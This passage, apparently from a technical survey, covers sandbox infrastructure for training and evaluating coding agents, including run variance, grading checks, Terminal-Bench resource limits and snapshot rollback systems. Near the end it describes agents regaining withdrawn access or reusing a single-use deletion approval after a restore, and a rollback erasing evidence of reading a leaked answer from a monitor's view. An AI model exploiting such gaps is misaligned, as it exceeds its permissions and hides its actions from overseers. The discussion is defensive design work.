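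Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the combined effect. They ran three models on SWE-bench Verified with two agent programs and two temperature settings, ten times for each combination, for a total of 60,000 rollouts. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs with the same settings was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation, and Qwen3-32B still scored between 19.8% and 25.2% with one of the agent programs. Rollouts of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. The experiment doesn't separate variation caused by the model's arithmetic from variation caused by the sandboxes.

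Some variation is unavoidable if the model solves a task only some of the time. If it solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the results are independent, the standard deviation of its score over $N$ tasks is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

If an agent solves each of 500 tasks half the time, the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its score between runs is 2.2 percentage points. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, $\sigma$ is zero. Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points, which is plausible if agents solve some tasks consistently, fail others consistently, and vary on the rest.

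With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two equally good models could easily score up to 4 points apart on a single run each. Running each model ten times reduces that margin to about 1.3 points.

### Digests, pinned packages and clocks

Operators usually refer to an image by a tag, such as `python:3.12`. The publisher can move the tag to a newer image, for example after fixing a security flaw. A digest always identifies the same image.

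Amazon's cluster checks for a newer image whenever a request uses a tag. This suits ordinary web services, which should get security fixes promptly, but in training it could give two rollouts in the same group different starting states if the tag was reassigned to a new image between them. Yan and colleagues specified images by digest, which identifies one exact image, in all their campaigns and experiments. This also kept the rollout and grading images identical.

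A digest identifies an image but doesn't keep it available. Amazon's team rebuilt the expired base image mentioned earlier, switched to a digest and set the registry to keep images for longer.

Package versions also need to be fixed. `pip install requests` installs the newest suitable release of `requests`, a Python library, while `pip install requests==2.31.0` installs that exact version. Even then, pip still chooses the versions of the packages that `requests` depends on. A lock file solves this by listing every package with its version, usually with a hash of each download. If the operator installs all the listed packages while building the image, the image digest covers them too.

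The date is harder to control because containers share the host's clock. One solution is to load a small library that intercepts a program's requests for the time and returns a chosen date, perhaps that of the base commit. The clock should keep running from that date, since a program that waits five seconds would never finish if the clock were stopped. A false date can break encrypted connections, because the certificates that identify servers are valid only for a limited period, but this is less of a problem in a sandbox with no network access.

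An operator also needs to check that the intended settings have taken effect. Before grading, Sandman's probe compares eight conditions with their declared values: network access, processor quota, permitted processor cores, memory limit, user, time limit, hash seed and time zone. It doesn't check the date. Yan and colleagues deliberately declared the wrong time limit and hash seed for 240 sandboxes, and the probe rejected every one. It also caught a real mistake in 116 of 7,514 stored readings, where the declared and actual memory limits differed, one being 8 GiB and the other 16 GiB.

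### Which conditions changed the verdict

Yan and colleagues tested which settings matter by grading the reference patches of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks while varying eight conditions. The patches stayed the same, so any change in verdict had to come from the conditions or from unstable tests.

| Condition | Values compared | Tasks whose verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Egress | Open or denied | 11 |
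| Processor quota and permitted cores (two conditions) | Unlimited or one processor; all cores or one | 4 |
| Memory limit | Four times the requested memory or equal to it | 0 |
| User | Root or an ordinary user | 0 |
| Shared memory, which processes use to exchange data | 64 MiB or 1 GiB | 0 |
| Hash seed | Unset or 0 | 0 |
| Time zone | UTC or one of ten fixed alternatives | 0 |

The researchers used a fractional factorial design to test eight two-way choices in 16 configurations. Grading each patch twice per configuration took 16,000 test runs, compared with 256,000 for all $2^8 = 256$ possible configurations. They also graded each patch four times in a separate reference configuration.

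The design works by varying four conditions in every possible combination and calculating the other four from them. If −1 and +1 stand for the two values of each condition, the user setting, for example, is

$$\text{user} = \text{cores} \times \text{memory} \times \text{egress}.$$

Each condition then has one value in eight of the 16 configurations and its second value in the remaining eight, and the other conditions are balanced across the two halves. Comparing the halves shows the effect of that condition alone.

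Testing fewer configurations makes combined effects harder to identify. The 28 possible pairs of conditions fall into seven groups of four, and the design can't separate the effects of pairs in the same group. If a test failed only when both the memory limit and the network were restricted, the researchers couldn't tell from the results alone whether that pair or one of the three others in its group was responsible. To compensate, they checked every changed verdict against the test logs by hand.

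Of the 500 tasks, 481 were stable, 15 depended on the conditions, and two were flaky, meaning their verdicts varied without a change in conditions. The last two failed consistently because of how their images had been built and from what. Each patch was graded 36 times, so a test that fails 5% of the time had an 84% chance of failing at least once. A test that fails 1% of the time had only a 30% chance, so a few flaky tasks that rarely fail may have gone unnoticed.

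For these tasks, an operator should concentrate on keeping network access and processor limits constant, though that priority may not hold for other collections. Yan and colleagues also examined 2,401 tasks from SWE-Gym and found that the results of 115 (4.8%) depended on the conditions. Memory also affected results there, as the tests for 22 tasks from modin, a data-processing library, ran out of memory at 8 GiB but passed at 16 GiB.

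Reference patches are also less sensitive to run conditions than the patches agents write. Changing the user didn't affect any SWE-bench reference patch, but it changed the verdict on some agents' patches that had installed stub packages, which are simplified stand-ins for real ones.

### Testing each task with a correct patch and an empty one

Yan and colleagues check every task before training. The reference patch has to pass twice and an empty patch has to fail twice, each time in a new sandbox configured like the training sandboxes. A failed reference patch points to a broken environment or unsuitable conditions, and a passing empty patch means the tests don't detect the bug. The check takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task.

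Two tasks from Django, a Python framework for building websites, failed the check because their official tests passed an empty patch. The largest of Sandman's four campaigns had already trained on both. When the researchers regraded the passes from these two tasks with better tests, 19% to 23% were wrong. These false passes made up only 0.31% to 0.37% of the campaign's rewards, but an update typically used 32 rewards, so one occurred about every eight to ten updates.

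Passing twice is weak evidence that a test is stable. If a test wrongly fails with probability $f$, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ runs is $1-(1-f)^n$. For $f = 5\%$, two runs would show a failure only 10% of the time. The 50 runs that Golubev and colleagues used would show one 92% of the time, but they take 25 times as much computation. A sensible compromise might be to run every task's tests a few times, then repeat them for any task that gives a surprising result during training.

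Snorkel AI, a company that helped develop Terminal-Bench, ran its reference solutions and graders both in parallel and back to back, which exposed failures that never appear in a single clean run. Such failures can happen, for example, when two tests use the same file or when a server is left over from the previous test.

These checks all grade patches that are already stored, so they don't cover how the training system extracts an agent's patch. They also remove tasks, which changes what the model learns from. Yan and colleagues therefore treat extraction as something to test separately.

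### What one false pass does to a group

A single wrong verdict can have a large effect on training because GRPO compares rewards within a small group. Suppose a task is too hard for the model and all eight rollouts fail, but the grader wrongly passes one. The mean reward is 0.125. The population standard deviation, which divides by the full group size of eight, is

$$\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331.$$

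The advantages are then

$$\hat{A}_{\text{false pass}} = \frac{1-0.125}{0.331} \approx +2.65, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{other}} = \frac{0-0.125}{0.331} \approx -0.38.$$

If all eight rollouts had been correctly marked as failures, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. Because one was wrongly marked as a pass, the update makes everything the model wrote in that rollout more likely and makes the other seven, which were no worse, less likely. The false pass also gets a larger advantage than a real pass on an easier task. If four of eight rollouts pass, each pass gets an advantage of only +1.

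The reverse happens when the model solves a task every time but the test wrongly fails one rollout. That rollout gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38. If a test wrongly fails 5% of correct rollouts, about a third of all-correct groups would contain at least one such error.

False passes are especially troublesome on tasks the model can't solve, because everything the model learns from those tasks comes from false passes. If each wrong patch has a 1% chance of passing, 7.7% of groups contain at least one false pass.

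Errors unrelated to what the model did mostly average out, but the Django errors would not. Those tests pass an empty patch, so repeated training on them would reward the model for giving up and make it do so more often.

A fixed divisor of 1, the alternative mentioned earlier, would reduce the advantages in the first example to +0.875 and −0.125. This limits the damage from a false pass but also weakens the signal from a real first success on a hard task. Both receive the same grade, so preventing false passes is better than adjusting the formula afterwards.

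### How memory limits changed Terminal-Bench scores

The resources available to an agent affect both its chance of success and the verdict it receives. Anthropic noticed this when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard and container problems were causing up to 6% of tasks to fail.

Kubernetes accepts two values for a container's memory, the amount it guarantees and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the amount the benchmark recommends for each task, so Kubernetes killed containers that briefly needed slightly more, even if the agent was about to succeed. The provider that runs the official leaderboard lets containers briefly exceed their allocation.

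Anthropic then tested six settings, from strictly enforcing the recommended resources to imposing no limit. It kept the Claude model, the agent program and the tasks the same.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure failures | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |
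| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Additional resources, up to about three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes. They barely raised the score because most of the agents that crashed were not on track to solve the task.

Going from that point to no limit cut failures by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4. Even if every rollout saved from crashing had passed, those passes would explain less than half of the increase. Agents were also using the extra resources to solve tasks in ways that had not been possible before.

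One task, for example, requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some agents first install a large set of data-science packages. Under tight memory limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. Strict limits therefore favour agents that use few resources, while generous limits favour agents that make good use of heavy tools. Both are reasonable to measure, but a score doesn't mean much unless the reader knows which limits applied.

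Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of computing resources and a higher limit for each task, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. It also suggests being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations match.

The threshold of three times is specific to this benchmark, and Anthropic has not rigorously tested models other than its own. A p-value of 0.40 also doesn't prove that resources below the threshold have no effect. Scores in the moderate range still varied by almost 2 points, which can change a leaderboard ranking.

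### Repairing and versioning Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench's developers reviewed the version 2.0 tasks and tested them adversarially before release, but within months users had filed more than 50 defect reports. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) describes the audit that followed. AI agents collected the reports and records of past attempts, classified the problems and proposed repairs. Another agent reran the reference solutions, and the maintainers decided what to change.

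The audit found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks, and some tasks had more than one problem. In 57% of the 28, the instructions and the tests disagreed. For example, one task asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests required the Spark SQL format. Eight tasks had too few resources. Twelve had drifted because something outside them had changed, although the release notes for version 2.1 list only nine.

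Drift was hard to find by reading the tasks. The cheaper AI models that Buchanan and colleagues tried as auditors often gave conflicting answers about it, so the researchers relied on rerunning the reference solution. They removed the outside dependency where possible and otherwise pinned its version. When a task had too few resources, they raised its allocation to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and tests had needed.

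The researchers ran 19 agents on both versions. Individual scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). No agent moved by more than three places. An old score is a poor measure of what an agent can do but still a fair guide to which agents are better, except when their scores are close.

Most of the change in pass rates on the repaired tasks came from fairer tests. Five tasks whose repairs centred on the grader rose from pass rates of 15% or lower to above 50%, and they accounted for about 63% of the total change. But environment fixes alone changed the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.5 points in an earlier revision by the company Z.ai, which Buchanan and colleagues cite.

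Time limits had an even larger effect for some agents. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, switching from the agent program Codex to a simpler one called Terminus-2 lowered the score by about 20 points under the normal limits. Allowing up to 32 times as much time closed most of the gap. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. The time limit had made Terminus-2 look less capable when it was mostly just slower.

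Terminal-Bench 4.0 applies these findings by using Anthropic's method of running the tasks with a lot of spare resources and then choosing limits that don't affect the results. Every task now has a time limit of 8 hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. This makes the scores less sensitive to a slow server, but also a weaker measure of how efficiently an agent works. The new version also fixes 19 tasks and removes 8, leaving 66.

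They also introduced a rule for deciding what to do with old results when the benchmark changes. It depends on which of the three parts of the version number increases:

| Part of the version number | What changed | What happens to old results |
|---|---|---|
| First, as in 4.0 to 5.0 | The tasks, or the tools, data or resources available to agents | Run the agents again |
| Second, as in 4.0 to 4.1 | The grader | Grade the stored work again |
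| Third, as in 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Documentation, or details that shouldn't affect the score | Keep them |

Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has copied the agent's finished work out of its container and graded it in another, so a corrected grader can regrade the stored work without running the model again. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists version 4.1 as the same 66 tasks with updated graders, which fits the rule.

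Under the rule, pinning the version of a changing dependency counts as a minor change that leaves old results valid, but this is right only if the dependency hasn't changed since the agents ran. If it has, some of the old results come from a different environment, and the agents should run again.

### When variation is useful

If an operator removes every source of variation, a model trained under those conditions may learn habits that work nowhere else. It might rely on running as root, finding the project in `/repo` or having plenty of memory. Users' computers differ in all these ways. Buchanan and colleagues describe freezing an environment as trading realism for reproducibility.

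The results from Bjarnason and colleagues hint at this problem. They tested DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B that its developers trained further using an agent program called R2E-Gym. With random sampling, it scored 34.4% in R2E-Gym and 31.4% in a program it had never seen, though the gap may not come from the training because R2E-Gym also has more features. At temperature 0, however, DeepSWE-preview scored only 19.2% in R2E-Gym, below Qwen3-32B's 22.3%. Any gain from the training seems to have depended on how the model's output was sampled.

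Changing the agent program can affect the result far more than changing the sandbox. Devstral-2, another model in the study, scored 63.5% with the simple program and 34.9% with R2E-Gym.

An operator can vary conditions between groups of rollouts but keep them the same within each group, so the variation doesn't interfere with comparing rollouts. Mixing conditions within a group would produce misleading advantages, as the missing library did in the earlier date-parser example.

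The conditions still have to leave the task solvable. A test like Yan and colleagues' shows which tasks can run under varied conditions. The 481 stable tasks could run in different time zones or as different users without changing the verdict on a correct patch, or at least on the reference patch. The 11 tasks that depend on the network need a fixed network setting under which the reference patch passes.

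Neither Yan and colleagues nor Anthropic tested whether training under varied conditions produces a better model, so the benefit remains uncertain. A cautious operator would start with fixed conditions, which make faults easier to find, and then vary one condition at a time. The operator should record the settings of every rollout, because a failure that occurs in only one time zone is hard to reproduce without a record of which time zone was set.

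A benchmark needs a fixed configuration to rank models, and its developers should publish that configuration in full. Rerunning the best few models under different memory limits, time limits and agent programs would show whether their order depends on the configuration.

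## Restoring state: resets, snapshots and rollback

An operator can start every rollout of a task from the same state by giving each one a new sandbox from the same image. Some jobs also need to restore a state from partway through a task. A training method might branch several rollouts from that state to compare what the model does next. If another job takes over the GPUs, the operator may want to continue the interrupted rollouts later instead of repeating them. An operator who reuses a sandbox has to remove whatever the previous user left behind.

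### Files, processes and outside services

Suppose the agent repairing the date parser takes four actions. It edits `/repo/parser.py`, which Git tracks. It installs a package, which pip writes to a directory outside the repository. It starts a web server in the background to try out the parser. Finally, it posts a comment under the bug report on the project's online issue tracker.

The first two actions change files. The server is a running process, and much of its state is in memory, including the code it has loaded, its list of open files and its network connections. The comment is in someone else's database. In *Planarian*, a system for undoing agents' actions, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the files and processes in the sandbox "local state" and the data held by outside services "remote state". An agent can change remote state only through requests that the service accepts.

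The table compares five ways to return to the moment before the four actions:

| Method | Edited file | Installed package | Running server | Posted comment | Can it return to a point partway through a rollout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard` | Restored | Stays | Keeps running | Stays | Only for committed files |
| Fresh container | Restored | Removed | Gone | Stays | No |
| Filesystem snapshot | Restored | Removed | Keeps running | Stays | Yes, but only for files |
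| Virtual machine snapshot, including the disk | Restored | Removed | Gone | Stays | Yes |
| Replay in a fresh container | Restored | Removed | Gone | Stays | Roughly, but it repeats any earlier requests |

`git reset --hard` returns tracked files to a recorded version, and `git clean` deletes files in the repository that Git doesn't track. Neither command affects anything outside the repository.

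Replay starts a fresh container and reruns the agent's earlier commands up to the chosen point. It needs no snapshots, but the commands may behave differently the second time, and a long rollout takes a long time to repeat. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 14.2 seconds to return to an earlier point this way. Rerunning the commands took about half of that time, and restarting the agent's program and reloading its data took most of the rest.

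None of the five methods removes the comment. Guo and colleagues try to reverse such changes with compensating actions, which are requests that undo earlier ones. When an agent changes a database, for example, their system saves the original rows so it can write them back. Managing state this way added 1–3% to the completion time of system and database administration tasks. Compensation works only if the service offers a suitable request, and it can't undo anything people did after reading the comment.

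### Saving files in layers

A filesystem snapshot can use the layers that containers already have. The system makes the current writable layer read-only and adds an empty one on top to hold all later changes. To roll back, it replaces that top layer with a new empty one.

If the system takes a snapshot just before the agent edits the parser, the new layer contains the edited file and everything pip installed. Discarding the layer undoes both changes at once, however many files the package contained.

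Overlayfs, the standard layered filesystem in Linux, makes this difficult because it fixes the list of layers when the filesystem is mounted, and the system can't unmount it while a program has a file open. *TimeTravelContainer* describes the usual workaround in Docker, which is to stop the container, save its files as an image and start another container from that image. This loses everything in memory, so the server in the example would have to start again.

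Overlayfs also copies a whole file into the writable layer even if the agent changes only one line. Some filesystems, such as XFS, avoid this by letting two files share blocks, so an edit duplicates only the blocks it changes, typically 4 KB each.

File snapshots are enough when no running process has to be restored. The agents that build environments for DSec call `pack_diff`, which saves the changes made to a sandbox's disk so that new sandboxes can start from them. Huang and colleagues use this instead of a separate image-building system.

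### Saving running processes

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) can save a running program without requiring changes to it. It first freezes all the processes in the group so that nothing changes during copying, then collects their state from the kernel and writes it to disk. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) lists threads, process IDs, open files, signal handlers and namespaces among the state CRIU captures. CRIU also saves the contents of memory.

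To restore the group, CRIU creates new processes with the same IDs, reopens their files, puts their memory back and lets them continue. The web server would carry on from the instruction where it stopped, with the same parser code loaded.

CRIU can reduce the time spent copying memory by saving only the pages (small blocks of memory) that have changed since the previous checkpoint. Dong and colleagues still put the time for such a checkpoint at 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. *TClone* (2026), a paper on a system for copying graphical environments, describes this as acceptable for moving or recovering a program but too slow for an agent that branches often.

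Linux can copy a process on the same machine much faster with the `fork` system call, which creates a child process that shares its parent's memory. At first the kernel copies only the page tables, which record where each page of memory is. It duplicates a page when the parent or child writes to it. A system can therefore keep a frozen copy of a process as a template and fork the template whenever it needs that state again.

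The template takes up memory and disappears if the machine restarts. `fork` also copies only the thread that calls it. If another thread held a lock at that moment, the child has no thread that can release its copy of the lock and may wait for it forever. Network connections are also a problem, because the parent and child would both try to use the same connection.

With a virtual machine snapshot, the operator doesn't have to decide which processes belong together. The virtual machine monitor pauses the guest and saves its memory, processor state and virtual devices. The operator also needs a copy of the virtual disk from the same moment; a Firecracker memory snapshot doesn't include the disk. To restore the machine, a new monitor process attaches the disk, loads the saved state and resumes the guest kernel along with every program it was running.

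*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) reports that Firecracker can restore a snapshot in as little as 4 milliseconds. An agent may have to wait much longer for the programs inside the machine to respond.

### Restoring files and memory as a pair

Suppose the system restores the files in the example but leaves the server running. The original bug is back in `/repo/parser.py`, but the server still has the edited version in memory. A test that sends the date 29 February to the server will pass, so the rollout could receive a reward for a repair that is no longer on disk.

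Restoring only memory causes the opposite problem. Suppose the system saves the server's memory after the agent installs the package, and the agent later uninstalls the package. The restored server still depends on the package's files, which are no longer on disk. It may work for a while and then crash when it tries to load a part of the package that wasn't already in memory.

The system must save files and memory as they were at the same moment. If a server writes a record to disk after the file snapshot but before the memory snapshot, its restored memory will indicate that the record exists, but the file won't contain it. The system therefore has to stop the processes, save files and memory, and then let the processes continue. When it restores them, the files must be in place before the processes run. *Survivor* (2019) follows this order, using CRIU and file snapshots to recover services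 after an attack.

The model's conversation also has to match the restored state. If it still includes the message that pip installed the package, the model may write code that imports the missing package. Guo and colleagues keep the conversation and add a description of the restored state and of what happened in earlier attempts, which helps an agent avoid repeating a mistake. For comparing rollouts in training, cutting the conversation back to the same point as the sandbox would be cleaner, since otherwise some rollouts would start with information that others lacked.

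### DeltaBox

Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox for tree search, in which an agent tries several next steps, scores the results and returns to a promising earlier point to try something else. In the searches they studied, an average step changed 12.2% of the process's memory and only about 0.005% of the data in its files. A full snapshot after each step would therefore mostly copy data the system had already saved.

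For files, DeltaBox uses a modified overlayfs that can switch layers while programs have files open. It numbers each arrangement of layers and records the current number when a program looks up a file. If the current number is different at the next access, the kernel looks up the file again in the current layers.

DeltaBox saves the agent's memory at each checkpoint by forking its process and freezing the child as a template. CRIU also saves a copy in the background. To return to the checkpoint, DeltaBox switches the file layers and forks the template. If it has deleted the template to free memory, it restores the CRIU copy instead. In both cases, the restored process waits until its files are ready.

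Checkpoints happen while the model is generating its next command, so the agent doesn't have to wait for them. Dong and colleagues compared the average times with those of E2B and CubeSandbox, which save and restore a whole microVM:

| System | Work per checkpoint | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |

The researchers ran this comparison themselves, using recorded tree searches on SWE-bench tasks and their own installations of the other two systems. A search had 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 restores on average. With E2B, that would take about

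$$26.4 \times 1.072 + 27.8 \times 0.425 \approx 40 \text{ seconds}$$

per search, and the total for CubeSandbox is almost the same. When the researchers replayed 12 complete searches, saving and restoring state took 41.5% of the execution time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox. With DeltaBox, it took 1–2%.

Copying memory accounts for only part of the gap. For 61% of E2B's restore time, the virtual machine was already running and the system was waiting for the agent's program inside it to respond. DeltaBox avoids this wait by restoring processes within a virtual machine that never stops.

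DeltaBox also separates the branches of a search less strongly than E2B and CubeSandbox, which normally put each branch in its own virtual machine. DeltaBox runs many branches in one virtual machine with a shared guest kernel, so if one branch crashed the kernel, all of them would end. DeltaBox doesn't roll back the kernel or any files outside the directory tree it manages. If pip installed the example's package outside that tree, the package would remain after a rollback.

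The example's web server would also prevent DeltaBox from using its fastest method, forking, which is safe only if the agent's process has a single thread and no child processes at the checkpoint. DeltaBox would have to restore the CRIU copy instead. This took 9.29 milliseconds on average in tests where the template had been deleted, but it might take longer for a larger group of processes.

DeltaBox can also start a group of training rollouts by forking one prepared process many times. It created up to 64 copies 10 to 25 times faster than E2B or CubeSandbox. From these times, the researchers estimate that GPUs would be busy 95–97% of the time with DeltaBox, compared with 66–67% for E2B and 47–57% for CubeSandbox. The estimate is for training a 7-billion-parameter model in strict stages, where the GPUs sit idle until all the sandboxes are ready. Systems that create sandboxes while training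 continues would gain less from DeltaBox.

DeltaBox is most useful when an agent often returns to intermediate states. A training run that starts every repair from the original image doesn't need DeltaBox's rollback features.

### Checking a sandbox before reusing it

Sandman can reuse a grading sandbox after cleaning it. Yan and colleagues found that `git reset` and `git clean` were not enough, because tests also change things outside the repository.

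When Sandman creates a sandbox for reuse, it records a baseline of the state that tests are known to change. The baseline covers the repository, installed packages, parts of the system and home directories, environment variables, the time zone and running processes. After each grading, Sandman compares the sandbox with the baseline and reverses any differences. If it can't, it deletes the sandbox and uses a fresh one. It also retires a sandbox after eight reuses, or sooner if a verdict contradicts an earlier one for the same patch.

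How often a sandbox can be reused depends on the tasks, so a rate measured on one collection may not hold for another. On SWE-bench Verified, only 8 of 64,199 checks required a fresh sandbox. On SWE-Gym, 593 of 2,505 (23.7%) did, mostly because grading had rebuilt compiled files or changed package records.

To test whether the checks prevent errors, the researchers planted harmful changes in some sandboxes and then graded real patches in them. Across 86 tasks, they ran 787 gradings with checked reuse and 787 with an ordinary Git reset. The ordinary reset led to 64 wrong outcomes, including all 60 cases that followed a planted change, while checked reuse led to none.

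Although no affected tasks were found among the 86, the error rate may still be above zero. Yan and colleagues give an upper bound of 3.4%. If that share of tasks were affected, the probability of finding none among 86 would be $(1-0.034)^{86}$, or about 5%.

Sandman normally doesn't check shared memory, some file permissions or installed files more than two directories deep. Even an accurate comparison also can't fix faults already in the baseline. In a separate training experiment, the researchers regraded 3,646 results from reused sandboxes and found four disagreements. One came from a flaky test and the other three from a single sandbox with an unexplained fault in pytest.

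Reusing sandboxes has a modest benefit. It cut the number of sandboxes created per grading by 29% compared with using each prepared sandbox once, and checking took a median of 0.23 to 0.51 seconds. But reusable sandboxes reserve memory and processors while they wait, and in simulations of eight recorded workloads, creating fresh sandboxes on demand used the fewest sandbox-hours. Fresh grading sandboxes, which Sandman uses by default, are therefore the simpler and less resource-intensive choice unless creating them causes serious delays.

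### Continuing after the GPU job stops

DeepSeek's cluster regularly interrupts training jobs to give their GPUs to other work. A rollout can lose hours of progress if the interruption destroys either the sandbox or the agent loop, the program that passes commands and outputs between the model and the sandbox.

In earlier versions of DeepSeek's system, the agent loop ran inside the GPU job. Interrupting the job stopped the loop but left the sandbox and all the agent's changes in place. DSec then used the command log mentioned earlier, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes as an ordered record for each sandbox. For example, if the sandbox had completed 40 commands but the loop's last saved state came after command 30, DSec returned the recorded results of commands 31 to 40 as the loop caught up.

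The training system therefore had to reconcile two records of the same rollout after every interruption. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists the log among the features of DSec's initial design. With version 4.1 of its models, DeepSeek moved the agent loop out of the GPU job. The agent's program and tools now run in one sandbox, and a separate container manages the rollout. Both keep running when the GPU job stops, and together they hold the rollout's complete state, so a restarted GPU job reconnects to them and continues.

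When training is suspended, the training system has DSec pause the waiting sandboxes to free memory. For a container, DSec freezes the processes and moves as much of their memory as possible to disk. For a microVM, it saves a snapshot and ends the Firecracker process. The next request to a paused sandbox resumes it automatically.

Huang and colleagues did not evaluate pausing, so its speed and memory savings are unknown. A paused container would probably be lost if its host crashed, because it still depends on the host's kernel, but a microVM's snapshot could survive if DSec stored it safely. Neither method pauses outside servers, which may close their connections to a sandbox that stays silent for an hour.

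DSec doesn't try to rescue a rollout if the agent crashes its own environment. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* treats the rollout as a failure and reports the crash to the training system. Restoring a snapshot would hide a consequence of the agent's actions that the model should learn to avoid.

### The danger of running a command twice

DSec returned recorded results because many commands are not idempotent. A command $f$ is idempotent if running it twice leaves the sandbox in the same state as running it once:

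$$f(f(s)) = f(s).$$

Deleting a temporary file with `rm -f` meets this condition. A command that edits text often doesn't. Suppose the date parser is off by one, and the agent corrects it with

`sed -i 's/day/day + 1/' parser.py`

which replaces `day` with `day + 1`. If a recovery system runs the command again, the line becomes `day + 1 + 1`. The tests fail, and the update penalises the model for a repair that was correct before the interruption.

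A recovery system can rely on a log only if the log records every command that ran. If the machine fails after a command changes a file but before the log stores the result, the system can't tell whether the change was made. Running the command again may repeat the change, and skipping it may leave the change out. When a request to an outside service is interrupted this way, *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, marks the outcome as unknown and never blindly repeats the request. In training, discarding the rollout is usually safest, because repeating it does far less harm than learning from a false reward.

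Outside services have their own protection against duplicate requests. A bank, for example, can ask for a unique reference number with each payment and ignore any payment whose number it has already seen. This works for ordinary programs, which resend the same request after a failure. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it works for an agent that returns to an earlier checkpoint.

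In one experiment, an agent made a payment through a simulated bank and was then restored to the moment before the payment. The model generated the request again with a new reference number, so the bank treated it as a new payment. This happened in all ten trials, whereas the agent never paid twice in ten trials without a restore. The experiment used only one model and one agent program, but the cause is general, because a model may write a request differently when it generates it again.

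A recovery system can avoid the second payment by returning the stored response instead of passing the request to the bank. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes Crab, a system that does this. Zheng and colleagues propose using a small language model to check whether a new request means the same as an earlier one. They have not built this and acknowledge that the model could make mistakes or be manipulated. In training, the operator could avoid the problem altogether by using a simulated bank whose records can be restored along with the sandbox.

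### State that should not come back

Restoring an exact copy of an earlier state can also bring back things that should have ended. Suppose an operator gives an agent a password, saves a snapshot and later withdraws the agent's access. Restoring the snapshot also restores the password, and the agent regains access if the outside service still accepts it.

Permissions meant for a single use have the same weakness. In another test by Zheng and colleagues, an agent received approval to delete one customer's data, and the researchers then restored the agent to its state just after the approval. The agent then tried to use the same approval to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the service checked only that the approval was genuine, and every attempt failed when the service kept its own list of used approvals. That list has to be stored outside the snapshot, or a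 rollback would erase it too.

When Agent libOS creates a copy from a checkpoint, it compares the saved permissions with the current ones and removes any that have expired, have been withdrawn or have a limited number of uses. It also drops actions that the model had requested but the system had not yet carried out. Otherwise, eight copies of a checkpoint with one pending email could send eight emails.

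Rollouts restored from the same snapshot can produce the same "random" numbers, because programs often generate them from state kept in memory, which the snapshot copies. If eight rollouts start from one snapshot and each uploads a file to shared storage under a random name, all eight may generate the same name, so each upload replaces the one before. A grader that later opened the file would score most of the rollouts on another rollout's work.

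Duplicated randomness is also a security risk. Brooker and colleagues explain that many encryption methods become unsafe if two machines use the same key with the same number that is meant to be unique. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) adds that copies of one virtual machine may have the same memory layout, which helps an attacker find a target in memory.

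Giving the kernel new random data after a restore helps only the programs that get their random numbers from the kernel. Others keep their own generator in memory and don't detect the restore. Linux handles this problem for `fork` by letting a program mark the memory that holds its generator. The kernel fills that memory with zeros in the child, and when the program finds the zeros, it gets a new seed. Brooker and colleagues propose a similar mark for virtual machine snapshots, which would also keep passwords and encryption keys from being written to disk.

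Some virtual machine systems supply an identification number that changes whenever someone restores or copies the machine. A program can check this number before it generates a key. The program has to support the check, so an operator who runs arbitrary task images can't rely on it.

Operators can fix the random seed to make tests repeatable and still give each restored sandbox new random data for encryption keys and names in shared services.

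A rollback should also leave the operator's records intact. If an agent reads a leaked answer and then returns to an earlier checkpoint, the restored sandbox may contain no trace of what it did, but the agent may still have the answer in its conversation. A monitor can detect this only if the command log is stored outside the sandbox and includes the steps the rollback removed.

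## Desktop and browser environments

A coding agent mostly changes files and processes, which an operator can save and restore. An agent that uses a mouse and keyboard also depends on what the screen shows and on records held by web servers. Suppose an agent has to file an expense claim. It reads a receipt in an email, copies the amount into a form on the company's expenses website and clicks "Submit". A graphical environment adds several kinds of state that can affect the result:

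| Kind of state | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Screen contents | The "Submit" button is below the visible part of the page |
| Window focus | A pop-up becomes the active window and receives the text meant for the form |
| Animation | A menu is still sliding into place when the click arrives |
| Login session | The session has expired, so the website shows a sign-in page |
| Several applications | The amount in the form no longer matches the one in the email |
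| Server-side data | An earlier rollout has already claimed the same receipt |

A shell command normally returns its output and exit code when it finishes, but a click returns nothing, so the environment needs a rule for when to take the next screenshot.

### One click and the next screenshot

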